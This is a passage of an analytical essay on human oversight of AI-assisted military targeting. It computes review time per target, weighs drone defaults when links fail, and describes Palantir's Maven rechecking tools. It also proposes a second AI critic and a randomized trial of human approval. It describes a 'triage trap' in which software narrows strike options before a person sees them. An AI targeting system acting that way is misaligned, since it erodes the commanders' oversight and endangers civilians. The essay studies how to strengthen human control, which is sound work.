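A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by the 1,000 strikes of the first day of the war with Iran and arrives at roughly 86 seconds for each decision. That is right only if one team handles every target in turn. If R reviewers each work H hours, and each of N targets needs k separate reviews, then

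minutes for each review = 60 × R × H ÷ (N × k).

For 1,000 targets in a single 12-hour shift, this gives:

| Arrangement | Time for each review |
|---|---|
| One commander approves everything | 43 seconds |
| 10 reviewers, one review per target | 7.2 minutes |
| 50 reviewers, one review per target | 36 minutes |
| 50 reviewers, three reviews per target | 12 minutes |

A staff of 50 has time to open a recent image of each target and compare it with the file. The commander who signs the whole list does not have that time, and her approval mostly reflects trust in the staff. She could instead spend 20 seconds on each of 950 routine targets and about eight minutes on each of the 50 that worried her staff most. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could clear all 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours, so a hurried headquarters might find that pace attractive.

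Planners can review buildings weeks before a war, but they have less choice about when to review moving targets. If 60 appear in one hour, each of ten reviewers can spend ten minutes per target, but a launcher may drive away within five minutes.

Larger wars would strain even a big staff. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired American general David Deptula recalls planners telling him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. He expects a war with China to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. At 10,000 a day, the 50 reviewers would have 3.6 minutes for each target.

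### Lost links and automated checks

Jamming prevents operators from approving a strike during flight, but designers can still choose what the weapon does when it receives no answer. If the link fails on three missions in ten, a drone that attacks unless somebody stops it will fly those three unsupervised. A drone that needs approval to fire will not attack any launchers it finds on those missions.

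In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew could still decide whether to fire, but poor communications deprived them of information that might have changed their decision. A weak link could similarly leave a drone operator able to approve a strike after the picture had become too poor to identify a lorry.

A person can do more at the earlier points, where no radio link is needed, and software can help. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that these functions look for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Palantir had earlier shown a tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the tool always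 checks the no-strike list, while users choose the search radius and any other data.

Such software could recheck every entry each night, which no staff could do. Suppose 10 of 1,000 entries are bad, and the software flags eight of those and 5 per cent of the good ones, producing about 58 warnings. At half an hour each, reviewers could investigate the warnings in 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. But only about one warning in seven would be correct, and tired staff might begin to dismiss them unless each warning blocked the strike until somebody answered it.

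The software can find only what is in its data. If an analyst's remarks are in an unconnected system, as they reportedly were for Minab, the software will miss them just as the planners did. More data can also mislead. Palantir's engineers suggest adding mobile phone locations to show where civilians are. In its study of a similar Israeli system, Human Rights Watch warns that such data could lead commanders to think an area is nearly empty when its residents have no electricity to charge their phones.

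### Proposals for faster oversight

War on the Rocks argues that Western forces cannot keep their current review process at the speed AI makes possible, and should redesign it rather than abandon it. Allied governments would first agree which judgements must stay with people. A second AI would then test each recommended strike against legal, ethical and strategic objections before a commander saw it.

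The essay acknowledges that checking a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. It also describes a "triage trap", in which software narrows the options before a person sees any. A critic that reads the same outdated database may also misidentify the school as a barracks. It would need separate sources, such as recent images, civilian-made maps and the school's own website.

Reviewers could also save time by checking lower-risk targets more quickly. Ten reviewers working 12 hours have 7,200 minutes in total, enough to give the 100 riskiest targets half an hour each and the other 900 almost five minutes each. Simple rules for choosing the 100, such as the age of the last check and the distance to the nearest school, would be easier to audit than a score that nobody could explain.

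*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that the Pentagon certify a system before awarding a contract, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely settled by the time soldiers receive it. The Patriot case supports this argument, since an operator could not compensate in one minute for overly broad criteria that engineers had programmed years before. However, certification would not have updated the Minab file, because that fault was in the data, not in a weapon's design.

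Reviewers also need practice at overriding the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training them on cases in which the machine is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it does not harm their careers when managers measure throughput. Praising an officer for clearing 100 files an hour teaches her colleagues to clear files without opening them. Hawley likewise wants crews to train on hard cases instead of repeating drills, and to learn from experience when to trust the system.

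### A trial of human approval

An exercise could test whether these changes work. Researchers would plant errors of all four kinds in a realistic list of targets and give the same list to four randomly chosen groups. The first group would accept the software's recommendations without review. The second would have 20 seconds to review each target, and the third would have ten minutes and a recent image. In the fourth, software would recheck every target and people would investigate only its warnings.

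The planted errors should be rare, perhaps one target in 50, because reviewers who expect constant mistakes will look harder than they do at work. To distinguish a group that catches 70 per cent of the errors from one that catches 50 per cent, researchers would need about 93 planted errors in each group, and so about 4,650 targets per group. They would need more if each reviewer handled several errors. They should also count the lawful targets that reviewers wrongly refused, since somebody who refused everything would catch every error. For moving targets, the groups would watch recorded video, and researchers would cut the link on some missions.

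An exercise cannot reproduce the pressure of a real campaign. In a wartime trial, every target would keep its normal safeguards, and some, chosen at random, would also go to an extra reviewer who had fresh intelligence and could stop the strike. Investigators who did not know which targets had received the extra review would later establish what had been at each site, including those the reviewer had removed from the list. If 1 per cent of ordinary strikes were wrongful and the extra review halved that, the trial would need about 4,700 targets in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks of the war with Iran, more than the roughly 9,400 the trial would need in total.
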